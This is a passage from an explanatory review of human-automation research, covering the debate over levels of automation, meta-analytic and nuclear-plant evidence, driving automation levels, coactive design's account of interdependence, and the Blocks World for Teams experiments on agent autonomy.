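Sheridan, whose scale started the argument, was less hopeful than its defenders, writing that a science of dividing functions between people and machines might be unachievable and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Christopher Miller accepted that sorting a complex problem into levels can reveal some causes and effects, but thought that it loses the details a designer needs. Neelam Naikar argued, in Kaber's summary, that levels describe who does what, but designers also need to know who can do what. A team that knows only the current division of labour cannot tell who could step in when it breaks down.

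*Tomorrow's Human-Machine Design Tools*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, proposed coactive design as a replacement for levels of automation. In Kaber's summary, the designer defines the automation by its interaction with people, then analyses their interdependence to decide what should be automated. The proposal mattered because one argument for keeping levels was that researchers had nothing better to give designers.

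### What the degree of automation predicts

The defenders' best evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended their analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and "lumberjack" refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. For example, the more a computer helps a surgeon navigate inside a patient, the better the surgeon should perform while it works, and the worse when it fails.

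The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if it had a higher level of automation for the same type of function, or if it also automated a later type in the sequence from acquiring information to acting. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 when the rankings match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers then averaged the values across experiments.

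| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better with more automation |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse with more automation |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | Better, but five of the eight found no relation |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, just short of statistical significance |
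| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower, barely significant |

The degree of automation predicted all four outcomes that matter to the dispute, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The benefit in routine work is fairly well supported. The costs are smaller and rest on fewer experiments. The workload results conflict, and in two experiments more automation made people feel much busier.

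For a designer, the most useful finding concerns the step from automation that only analyses information to automation that also recommends or chooses an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the trade-off was far sharper, with a tau of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that if people may have to take over, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This is the kind of guidance that Johnson and colleagues said levels could not give. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears.

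The meta-analysis also supports one of the critics' objections. Its method can rank two designs only when one is at least as automated as the other in every respect. If one design has a high level of information analysis and the other has a low level of action selection, the researchers saw no way to tell which is more automated. None of the 18 experiments required such a comparison, but a real design team may well face one.

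Another result is more awkward for coactive design. The researchers found no sign that the way a machine displayed its workings changed the size of the trade-off. If observability protects people from losing track of the machine, one would hope to see some effect. The researchers were reluctant to read much into this because the comparison had little statistical power.

### Evidence from realistic work

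The case against the meta-analysis is mostly about who took part in its experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their contribution to the 2018 exchange, that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students. When they looked at those four separately, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures. Military personnel doing a job outside their own expertise did worse at routine work with more automation, while airline pilots in a full simulator did better. Another group of military personnel, using a laboratory simulator, showed no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning thought levels might predict behaviour in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubted that more detailed levels would do better with complex tasks.

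They also found practitioners who had tried levels and given up on them. Several airlines had defined levels of cockpit automation in a simple ranked order and required pilots to follow it. The airlines then learned that pilots select autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fit a single ranking, and they rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the room had found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response doesn't prove much, but the airlines' experience is stronger evidence because they had put levels into practice.

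Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with varying amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas under the lumberjack model it should fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

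Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue that this was not a proper test, for five reasons. A valve in the plant failed but the procedure system never did, so the crews handled the fault with the automation's help, and more help would naturally do them no harm. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern. With eight crews in each condition, there may have been too few to reveal a difference. The study did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance during a failure.

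The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it removes most of the study's value as evidence against the prediction about breakdowns. The objection about situation awareness is weaker because knowing which readings matter is part of understanding a situation, even if Wickens and colleagues had another part in mind. They conceded that data from real operators in complex settings had been scarce in 2013, and they called the question open.

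Other research in nuclear power does little to close it. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that more automation brought better performance and lower workload but also lower situation awareness, as the lumberjack model predicts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed research on adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during use. It found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation, and helped them notice failures and recover, though it described the research as limited. If these findings hold up, the trade-off depends partly on when and how the automation shares the work, which one fixed number for the degree of automation would not capture.

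### Describing, predicting and guiding

People who argue about levels of automation often have different uses in mind, because a scale can describe a system, predict how people will perform with it, or guide its design.

A level of automation can clearly and briefly describe one function at one moment, such as software suggesting a diagnosis that a doctor approves. Problems arise when people assign a single level to a whole vehicle or mission. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that "levels of automation" began as a general description of how people and automation interact, and that readers wrongly took it to imply a conflict between human and machine control.

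Degree of automation has been a reasonably good predictor in laboratory studies with students, when one design clearly has more automation than the other. It is unsettled whether it predicts anything about experts in complex work. Coactive design is no better tested as a predictor. A designer who reasons from interdependence can say which abilities a change will remove, but nobody has pooled experiments to find out how often such forecasts come true, as was done with 18 experiments on degree of automation. The National Academies asked for models that predict performance numerically in both routine and failure conditions, including for teams of people and AI.

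Levels of automation give designers one fairly specific warning, about machines that choose actions for people who may have to take over, but they don't help with most design decisions. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or one that represents them all, and whether one member of the crew should talk to it or everyone. They found nothing useful in research on levels. They also warned against replacing levels with another single idea, such as teamwork. Coactive design is open to the same criticism, since it organises everything around interdependence.

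Kaber suggested using levels at the concept stage, to identify feasible ways of dividing the functions, and coactive design in detailed design and testing, when designers know what each party can do and how the work will flow. This is sensible up to a point, but Johnson and colleagues mainly object to starting with the division of work, and designers who settle it first may have to repair the coordination later. Kaber himself wanted designers to consider human-automation interaction from the concept stage, so that they would not have to retrofit a bad design or train operators to put up with it.

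### Vehicles and AI agents

Level scales have had the most influence in driving. The standards body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted them. At level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver supervises, decides when the system is suitable, and takes over immediately when necessary.

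Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argued that levels of automation contributed to fatal crashes. All five fatal Tesla crashes that they counted involved level 2 systems. At that level, the driver does whatever the engineers could not automate, which is mostly watching, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't watch for long without losing attention. Canellas and Haga compared the driver's position to joining a two-person team in which only your partner has the instructions. If your partner can't finish the job, you have to take over without warning, and you take all the blame if it fails. They also cited Sheridan (2018), who gave the regulator's vehicle categories as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

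SAE states that its levels are a classification and impose no requirements. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do, not according to test results. The complaint is therefore about manufacturers and regulators who treat the classification as if it settled what the driver needs. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the classification also leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves. Kaber warned that if engineers automate the easy hazards first, drivers may lose their skill at handling moderate hazards before those are automated as well.

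Researchers still use the categories. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of partly automated driving because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, and others that the workload was about the same as in manual driving. The shared label helps researchers collect comparable studies, even though they could not predict the findings from it. Car buyers may need something simpler. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding", because many don't understand their role at each level.

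Level scales for AI agents are repeating some of this history. Feng and colleagues' five levels, from operator to observer, follow the pattern of the 1978 list, which runs from the person doing everything to the computer ignoring the person. A single level could help a company or regulator state briefly how much supervision it requires, but it describes a working agent less accurately. A programming agent might run tests without asking, show its user a plan before rewriting a large file, and wait for approval before publishing anything, which puts it at three levels in one afternoon. Its developers could give each kind of action its own level, which would be closer to the 1978 list, since that covered one decision at a time. The user would still need some way to see what the agent was doing between approvals.

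## What does it mean for people and machines to be interdependent?

A level of automation specifies which party decides and which acts, but coactive design also needs a precise account of how the parties rely on each other. In 2014 Johnson and colleagues found that earlier writers had stressed the importance of interdependence without defining it precisely. They thought the dictionary definition, mutual dependence, was too simple. They defined interdependence as a set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage their dependencies. Some of these dependencies are required, and others are only opportunities to do better.

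### Capacity and dependence

Capacity is everything a party must itself have, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, to do an activity competently alone. Johnson and colleagues used the example of a robot that fetches a can of soda. The robot needs the skills to plan a route, avoid obstacles, open the refrigerator and pick up the can. It has to know where the refrigerator is, where it is itself, and what the right can looks like. It also needs enough battery charge and enough time. A robot with all the skills and knowledge still lacks the capacity to deliver the soda within 30 seconds if it moves too slowly.

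A party is dependent when it lacks a capacity that the activity requires in a given context, and independent when it has all the capacities required. The same robot can therefore be independent in the morning and dependent by evening, when its battery is low. Independence in this sense is close to self-sufficiency, but listing the required capacities also shows an engineer which one is missing. For example, an engineer who knows that a robot confuses soda cans with beer cans can work out what help it needs, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it usually manages alone.

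Dependence in this sense doesn't involve anybody else. A robot that can't open a refrigerator is dependent even in an empty house.

### Relationships that manage dependencies

According to Johnson and colleagues, a full description of an interdependent relationship includes the reason for the dependency and what the designer builds so that the parties can manage it. Often the reason is that one party lacks a capacity, but it can also be a rule. For example, a hospital robot may be able to carry controlled drugs but still need a pharmacist's approval for each delivery. The designer might then build a screen on which the pharmacist approves the delivery.

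Handling one dependency tends to create others. A guide dog can make up for a blind person's inability to see obstacles, but the dog needs to know where the person wants to go, so the person needs a way to direct it. A white cane also helps the person detect obstacles and creates no need to direct a partner, though it won't detect a low branch. A designer therefore can't list all the dependencies in a job at the start, and has to review the list after each design choice.

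Johnson and colleagues used the example of a train engine pulling a cargo car to explain why the relationships must be complementary. The car relies on the engine to move it, and if the joint activity is to move cargo from one town to another, the engine also relies on the car to hold the cargo. The coupling between them has to fit both and be strong enough on both sides to bear the load. Without the shared job, the engine could leave without the car. The analogy illustrates the coupling well but joint activity less well, because joint activity in Klein and colleagues' account requires parties that intend to work together.

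In a human-machine team, a complementary relationship is one in which each side must be equipped for its part. A button that lets nurses call the robot is useless if the robot can't interrupt what it is doing, and the robot's report of a blocked corridor is useless if it appears on a screen in an empty office.

### Required help and optional help

Interdependence is hard when an activity can't succeed without the other party, and soft when it can but working together would make it faster, more reliable or more robust. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs because it is too heavy for one have hard interdependence. If a neighbour stands at the bottom and warns them about the banister, their interdependence with the neighbour is soft.

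Johnson and colleagues gave everyday examples of soft interdependence, such as letting someone know you are running late, telling them to watch their step, offering to pick up their prescription because you will be passing the drug store, or mentioning that it has started to rain. No one's task requires these remarks. People make them because they know something about what the other person is doing and notice that a piece of information would be useful. A robot that communicates only when its own task requires it would not make such remarks.

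According to Johnson and colleagues, much of the robotics research of the time dealt with hard interdependence. This is understandable, because hard dependencies are easy to find. The task fails if an engineer misses one, whereas it still succeeds if she misses a soft one, though the team performs a bit worse than it could have.

Johnson and colleagues believed that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage soft interdependence. They based this on their "observations to date" and cited no study or figures. Part of the claim follows from the definitions. Any team that completes its task must have met all the hard dependencies, so these can't explain why one successful team does better than another. But individual skill could explain the difference just as well as soft interdependence. To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare teams whose members are equally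 skilled but exchange different amounts of optional help. The group's experiments with a simulated block-moving task are relevant because participants could exchange optional information.

### A robot that asks for help

The group based its model of a human-machine team on Fong's *Collaborative Control* (2001). Fong wanted the person to be a resource for the robot, supplying information and judgement much as the robot's own software modules do. Most earlier work on driving robots remotely had treated the robot as a tool.

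Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Robot as Partner*, described a robot that is driving forward when its range sensors disagree about whether something is in the way. A conventional robot can wait for the path to clear, which may take forever, make a detour that may waste its battery, or drive on and risk damage. Under collaborative control, it can also send its operator a camera image and ask whether the way is clear. The operator may see at once that the object is harmless.

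The system had about thirty kinds of message. The robot asked some questions about safety and others about the task, such as whether a moving figure was an intruder it should follow. Each question came with a priority, an expiry time, and the expertise and accuracy needed for a useful answer. A person can attend to only one question at a time, so the software used these attributes to choose which to present.

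Fong and colleagues then watched and interviewed people who used the system to explore a cluttered space. Novices said the robot's questions helped them understand what it was having trouble with. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering, though they agreed that the questions kept them involved. Different users gave quite different answers to the same question. The study did not compare performance with and without the questions, so it is better evidence that they keep people informed than that they get jobs done faster.

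Johnson and colleagues particularly admired that Fong modelled the robot's perception and reasoning separately in this design, so a person could help with either. He did not treat the robot as a closed system that takes commands and returns video. For example, the robot could ask "Are these rocks?" to get help with perception, or "Can I drive through?" to get help with judgement.

The coactive system model extends Fong's model by including the person's internal processes as well as the robot's, so help can go in both directions. Fong's robot could ask for assistance but had no way to notice that its operator had misread a map. The coactive model also allows for a person who acts on the world directly, such as a firefighter working beside a robot.

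Second, the parties can help each other with any process, including sensing and acting. A friend who mentions seeing the book you want in a local shop has done some sensing for you, and someone who holds a door open has done some acting for you. Help with one process can also affect another, as news of the book may change your plan for the afternoon.

Johnson and colleagues considered the third extension the most fundamental. It describes all the teamwork between the parties at an interface, separately from how each does its own taskwork. "Interface" here means the whole boundary between two systems, so its requirements apply to the robot's control software as well as the operator's display. A designer can replace the robot's planning software, or change her theory of how the operator thinks, and still describe the teamwork in the same terms.

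### Observability, predictability and directability

The requirements at this boundary are the three under which Johnson and colleagues sorted most of the ten challenges. Their full definitions are:

- Observability means that a party makes the relevant aspects of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the environment, visible to the others. It also means that the party can observe and interpret the signals that others give.
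- Predictability means that others can rely on a party's actions when they plan their own. The party must also take account of what the others are likely to do.
- Directability means that a party can influence what others do and that they can influence it. Commands count, and so do suggestions and warnings.

Each property runs both ways, so a robot that shows its operator everything but can't detect whether she is busy provides observability in only one direction.

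Johnson and colleagues derived one requirement of each of the three kinds from Fong's question about rocks, and all of them concern what the operator needs. Fong's software also provided some of what the robot needed from the operator, as the last column shows.

| | What the operator needs | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see the obstacle, through the camera image | To register whether an answer has come |
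| Predictability | To be able to count on the robot to ask before it drives on | To estimate how expert and accurate this operator is likely to be |
| Directability | An answer that decides whether the robot drives through | A way to draw the operator's attention, which is the question itself |

Fong put the question on a handheld computer, with a picture and a choice of yes or no. Johnson and colleagues called this a sufficient solution, though not the only one possible. They wanted designers to provide enough of the three properties rather than try to maximise them. A live stream of every sensor reading would have made the robot more observable but probably slowed the operator's answers. How much is enough depends on which relationships the designer has decided to support. An operator who only judges obstacles may not need to see the temperature of the motors.

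The advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to measure how well a design follows it. A designer can check that a picture of the obstacle reaches the operator, but needs trials to find out whether the picture is clear enough for a tired operator in bad light.

Johnson and colleagues support their claim that the three properties matter with a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists working with a remote robot in the desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They were puzzled by some of its decisions, and they had no authority over actions that only the robot could take. Johnson and colleagues read these as failures of observability, predictability and directability respectively. The match is close, but they chose the study to illustrate categories they already had. The study shows that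 such failures occur and cause trouble, but it does not establish whether three categories are enough.

*Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint Activity*, a later restatement of the framework, uses the same three properties to determine what information people and robots have to share. People learn to establish common ground over a lifetime of dealing with each other, but designers have to build that ability into a robot.

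### Predictable or legible?

Johnson and colleagues used "predictability" to cover two ideas that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had separated in 2013, and explained that they were merging them for simplicity. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal, and legible if it lets her work out the goal quickly and confidently. In their comparison with handwriting, your usual scrawl in your diary is predictable because your friends would expect to find it there, but it may not be legible.

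Their mathematical model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost C, which might be its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest. The predictability score is exp(−C), so it falls steeply as the path gets costlier. For legibility, the observer reasons backwards from the movement to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

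The first term is large if the movement so far would be an efficient start towards the goal. The second is how likely the observer thought that goal was beforehand.

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, about half a metre in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is going to pick up the one on the right. For simplicity, assume the observer thinks both cups equally likely at first, considers only the most direct way to finish each reach, and counts one unit of penalty for every 5 cm. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, after 20 cm it is 20 cm nearer to that cup but also about 17.5 cm nearer to the other, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 62%. If the hand swings out to the right first, after 20 cm it is about 17 cm nearer to the right-hand cup and only 10.5 cm nearer to the other, and the probability rises to 78%. But this reach is about 3 cm longer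 overall than the straight one, which cuts its predictability score by nearly half.

Dragan and Srinivasa confirmed in experiments with novice users that legibility and predictability can conflict in practice. They also found that exaggerating a movement too far beyond what people expected confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing, so the researchers limited how unpredictable a legible movement could be. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reported a later experiment in which legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and motion designed only to do the job could harm coordination.

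A designer who follows the coactive scheme might meet the predictability requirement by making a robot's arm move exactly as people expect, yet leave a co-worker unsure which cup it will take next. Legibility is arguably closer to observability, because the co-worker reads the robot's present intention from a signal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still treats the two as distinct, and recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification when its movement can't resolve the ambiguity.

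### Earlier theories of interdependence

The organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three types of interdependence in 1967, according to how the output of one unit affects another. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes to the whole without direct exchange, like two wards of the same hospital. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is another's input, as when a laboratory can't test a sample until somebody delivers it. In reciprocal interdependence, outputs go back and forth and each side has to keep adjusting, like a surgeon and an anaesthetist during an operation.

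Thompson's types are still used because an observer can usually identify them from the flow of work. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) uses them to label test tasks for AI systems, recording each task's most demanding type. It doesn't count exchanges between an AI agent and agents it creates, treating those as part of the original agent's own task. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments, found sequential, reciprocal and intensive interdependence about equally common. Intensive interdependence, which was added to Thompson's types later, usually means that members work on the same problem at the same time. None of the experiments had pooled interdependence, probably because the people and the AI always interacted to some extent.

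Johnson and colleagues thought the three types were relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working closely together. A robot and its operator might be reciprocally interdependent all day, but a designer could not tell from that label which of their exchanges needs a camera image. The label would also leave out optional help, such as a remark about the rain, because the next stage of work doesn't require it.

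Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, came closer to a design method. They defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities, and began a catalogue of dependencies with ways to manage each. For example, three workers who need the same machine can take turns in order of arrival, have fixed time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. The catalogue also covers activities that must happen at the same time and activities that produce something another activity uses. Coactive design pairs each reason for interdependence with a way to manage it in much the same way. Johnson and colleagues added the capacities of the particular parties and the option of helping when no constraint requires it. Malone and Crowston's work is broader in that it includes competitors and people with conflicting interests.

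Johnson and colleagues drew on the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who wrote about pairs of people in 1959, for the idea that interdependence is a matter of relationships. In Thibaut and Kelley's theory, each member of a pair also has some power over the other, which limits how freely either can use it. The coactive definition leaves out power.

### Unequal authority

Despite this omission, the definition fits most human-machine teams fairly well, even though the person is in charge. The relationships must be complementary but need not be equal. A nurse can order a robot to stop, while the robot can only ask her to clear a doorway, but both count as directability. Rules about who may do what count as reasons for a relationship, so a robot that needs approval is interdependent with whoever gives it. Johnson and colleagues wrote that designers should consider both partners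 in the same way, although their capabilities may differ.

What the definition doesn't provide is any way to describe how unequal a relationship is. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, used Thibaut and Kelley's theory to do this for departments in a company. In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager each decide whether to approve an order from an unknown customer. The sales manager gains 5 points if the credit manager approves, whatever he does himself. The credit manager loses 4 points by approving, because of the risk of a bad debt, but gains 2 if their decisions match. Victor and Blackburn calculated how much of each manager's result depends on the other's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sales manager scores 1.0, or total dependence, and the credit manager 0.33. (Their formula squares the points, which would make the second figure 0.2.)

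A similar imbalance can arise between a nurse and a hospital robot. If the robot needs her approval for every delivery but she can easily carry the samples herself, a broken approval screen stops the robot and barely affects her. After several years in which only the robot has made deliveries, she may no longer know where half the samples go. She has the same authority as before but depends on the robot much more. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson derived power from dependence and treated authority as legitimised power that comes with a role. On that view, a person can keep the formal right to overrule a machine while losing much of the power to do so.

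The coactive definition is harder to apply to conflicting interests because it covers only joint activity. The credit manager, for example, would rather refuse the order that his colleague wants approved. A robot usually has no interests of its own that could conflict with its operator's, but its owner might. A delivery company may want its robots to move quickly through a hospital that wants quiet corridors.

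### Does "soft" exclude anything?

"Soft interdependence" does exclude some cases, though the term risks covering everything because almost any two parties could help each other somehow. For example, a driver can't help her car decide when to inflate the airbag, because a crash is over before she could respond, and no screen or signal could change that.

Whether a dependency is hard or soft depends on the standard the team has to meet. Suppose the soda robot needs 40 seconds to fetch a can, or 25 if somebody opens the refrigerator for it. If the person who wants the soda will wait a minute, the robot's dependency on that help is soft. If she insists on 30 seconds, it becomes hard. A designer who classifies dependencies before setting the standard may leave out help that the team needs.

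The definition is weakest in accounting for the burden that help places on the team. Fong's experts grew tired of questions that may well have made the robot more reliable. Each question could improve one part of the task but took attention from something else, so it is unclear whether the team as a whole did better. It would be more useful to count help as soft interdependence only when it improves the team's overall performance despite that burden. Designers can seldom work this out in advance, but they can test it by running the task again without the help and checking whether the team does worse.

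## Does more autonomy make a team better? The Blocks World for Teams experiments

To test its ideas in a laboratory, the coactive design group needed a task that one player could finish alone but two could do better by helping each other. *Joint Activity Testbed* (Johnson, Jonker and colleagues, 2009) introduced Blocks World for Teams (BW4T), a computer game based on a classic AI planning problem about stacking coloured blocks.

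The game has nine rooms and a drop zone. Coloured blocks are scattered among the rooms, and the team must deliver some of them to the drop zone in a set order of colours. Each player, human or software, controls one avatar, which can carry one block at a time. Players cannot see each other, and they see only the blocks in the room they are in. Only one player can be in a room at a time. If a player drops a block in the hallway or delivers it out of order, it disappears.

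The researchers hid the players from each other on purpose. People who can see each other coordinate through glances and small movements, which are hard to record. In BW4T, players have to coordinate through a chat window, so the researchers can count their messages.

The order of colours controls how interdependent the players are. If the team has to deliver six red blocks, two players can fetch them separately and hardly need to talk, except to avoid searching the same rooms. If the order is red, blue, green, yellow, pink and white, a player holding the blue block has to wait until someone delivers the red one, and it helps to know where the other player saw green. The map and the players' abilities stay the same, so a researcher can change the players' interdependence without changing much else. Most of this interdependence is soft, because a single player could do the whole job given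 enough time.

### Four agents, one student

In the first experiment, published in 2012, Johnson and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the agent's autonomy. The participants were 24 students at Delft, 17 men and 7 women, aged 19 to 39. Each played with one software agent under four conditions.

| Treatment | What the student told the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each step, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
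| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | To find or deliver a particular colour | Which room to search next |
| 4 | To achieve the goal | Everything |

The researchers predicted from their two-by-two grid that burden would fall and opacity would rise as autonomy increased, so the most autonomous agent would not produce the best team. They tried to keep the grid's other problems, over-trust and under-use, out of the experiment. The agent never made a mistake or forgot what it had seen, so participants could not over-trust it. They could not under-use it either, because each treatment offered only the highest-level commands the agent could follow.

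They ranked the treatments partly by Sheridan and Verplank's levels, which was slightly awkward because they were critics of those levels. The scale did not separate treatments 1 and 2, since the agent makes no decisions in either, so the researchers also used neglect tolerance, the time a person can ignore a machine before it stops being productive.

In every treatment the agent reported only when it had finished an assigned task, not which blocks it had found or where it was going. The researchers left this information out deliberately, arguing that many real systems are about as opaque. Each student practised until proficient, played all four treatments, and then ranked them in a survey.

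| Measure | Result | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| How demanding the agent was to work with | Fell as autonomy rose | χ² = 34.2 |
| Awareness of what the agent was doing and would do next | Fell as autonomy rose | χ² = 49.7 |
| Time to finish the task | Improved, then got worse | Not significant (p = 0.20) |
| Time the agent stood idle | Fell sharply | Significant |
| Time the student stood idle | Fell slightly | No test reported |
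| Blocks lost | 3 in treatment 1, 5 in treatment 4, 2 in the others | No test reported |
| Times the agent kept the student out of a room | By far the most in treatment 4 | No test reported |
| Which agent students would play with again | Treatment 3 preferred | χ² = 22.2 |
| Which team performed best, in the students' view | 63% chose treatment 3, 17% treatment 4 | No test reported |

The χ² values come from the Friedman test, which checks whether people's rankings agree more than they would by chance. Here a value above 7.8 is significant, and the maximum, 72, would mean that all 24 students gave the same ranking. The students agreed strongly about awareness and somewhat less about burden. Their rankings of burden matched a count of the commands they gave.

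### What the completion times can and cannot support

The average times followed the predicted curve, but differences of that size would turn up about one time in five even if the treatments had no effect. Johnson and colleagues thought ordinary variation between runs had hidden the time lost to errors. Completion times varied by roughly 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical coordination error, such as both players fetching the same colour, added about 30 seconds.

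The experiment was much too small to detect an effect of that size. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation, and a student's four runs varied independently, the difference between two treatments' average times has a standard error of about 46 seconds. The researchers would have needed about 450 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 30-second difference. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that autonomy didn't affect speed, though the shape of the curve is also only weak evidence of an effect.

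Johnson and colleagues added that for 83% of the students, the most autonomous treatment was not the fastest. This gives their argument little support, because there were four treatments, and if autonomy had no effect, the most autonomous one would still fail to be the fastest for 75% of students on average. The 83% corresponds to 20 of 24 students, compared with the 18 expected by chance, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

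The group later described the result more confidently. *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, reports that they "saw performance inflections in time, in error rates, and in user rankings", meaning points where extra autonomy starts to make things worse. The user rankings support this, but the times don't, and the error rates need a closer look.

The most dramatic error was that both players sometimes carried a block of the same colour, which happened almost only in treatment 4. Only in that treatment could the agent choose its own colour. In the others, the student chose for both players and would have had to duplicate the work knowingly, so the result was unsurprising, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledged.

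Only ten blocks were lost in the whole experiment, which is too few to mean much. Treatment 4 would account for five or more of them by chance about 8% of the time. The group suggested that students lost blocks in treatment 1 because they were busy and in treatment 4 because they were confused. This is plausible, but it relies on separate explanations for only eight blocks across the two treatments.

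Blocked doorways are better evidence of poor coordination. In treatment 3 the agent also chose which rooms to search, so it could have got in the student's way, but it did so far less often. This is probably because a student who has just sent the agent to find a red block knows roughly what it is doing and can look for something else. However, the researchers pointed out that waiting outside an occupied room is sometimes the quickest option.

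The agent spent much less time waiting for commands in the more autonomous treatments, but the teams did not finish reliably faster. The players entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks in every treatment. These results qualify the common argument that autonomy makes better use of an agent by reducing its idle time.

### A remedy that nobody tried

The students' preferences are the strongest evidence that more autonomy can make a partner worse. Of the 24 students, 15 chose treatment 3 as the best team. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked it about once in ten thousand experiments. Their reasons included "predictable", "ability to anticipate" and "automatic, but still have control". One called the agent in treatment 3 the cleverest, although the agent in treatment 4 could do more. Another praised the low burden of treatment 3, although the students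 as a group had ranked treatment 4 as less demanding. Johnson and colleagues took this to mean that there may be kinds of burden other than giving commands.

The experiment also shows that burden can fall while opacity rises in the same system. This result is useful, but the design made it likely, because an agent that reports nothing about its plans becomes harder to follow as it makes more of them. The group itself called the problem obvious in such a simple setting. The students had to rank the treatments, so the survey shows that they agreed about the order but can't show how much awareness they lost.

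The researchers attributed the trouble in treatment 4 to autonomy without support for interdependence, but they had no treatment that combined high autonomy with such support. They could have tested their explanation by adding a version of treatment 4 in which the agent announced which block it was fetching and the student could redirect it. If that team had outperformed the teams in treatments 3 and 4, there would be some evidence that supporting interdependence fixes the problem. The results are equally compatible with the simpler advice to stop at treatment 3 and leave the planning to the person. That is closer to the advice from research on degrees of automation, that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions.

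### How people help each other

The 2015 paper briefly describes the second experiment, in which twelve people played without software agents in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight. The players could talk freely, and Johnson and colleagues recorded what they talked about as the order of colours became more complex.

The game has only two basic tasks, finding blocks and delivering them, but the players produced a wide variety of messages. They told each other where they had seen particular colours, and announced or asked about progress when somebody picked up a block. These messages weren't necessary to finish the task, but they typically made up about 60% of all communication, and their share grew as the order became more complex. In the easier games, players mostly exchanged locations and divided up the work, while in the more interdependent ones they mostly sent progress updates.

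The group inferred that these messages were important because they were frequent. This is a reasonable guess, because people don't usually keep supplying information that nobody uses, but the experiment was descriptive. The researchers reported no completion times and did not compare these teams with teams that could not exchange optional help. The six teams had 28 places in total, so some of the twelve people must have played in several teams, and habits from one team could have carried over into the next.

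The group then built a successor, RT4T (Reconfigurable Testbed for Teams), a three-dimensional first-person game that accepts any number of people and simulated robots. In the first scenario, the team clears a building by checking every room, escorting the "good guys" to safety and removing the "bad guys". The 2015 paper presented the testbed and a scheme for sorting measures by when researchers take them, but it reported no results from the testbed.

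### Agents that explain themselves

Other researchers took up BW4T, partly because it is easy to learn and control. In many experiments on human-AI teams, the two parties hardly act together. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Nathan Hughes and Ibrahim Habli examined 54 studies and found that in 18 of them the person's role was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. They doubted that findings carry over from one type of team to another. The BW4T studies, and one that uses a similar search game, are closer to joint activity because both players move around and can get in each other's way.

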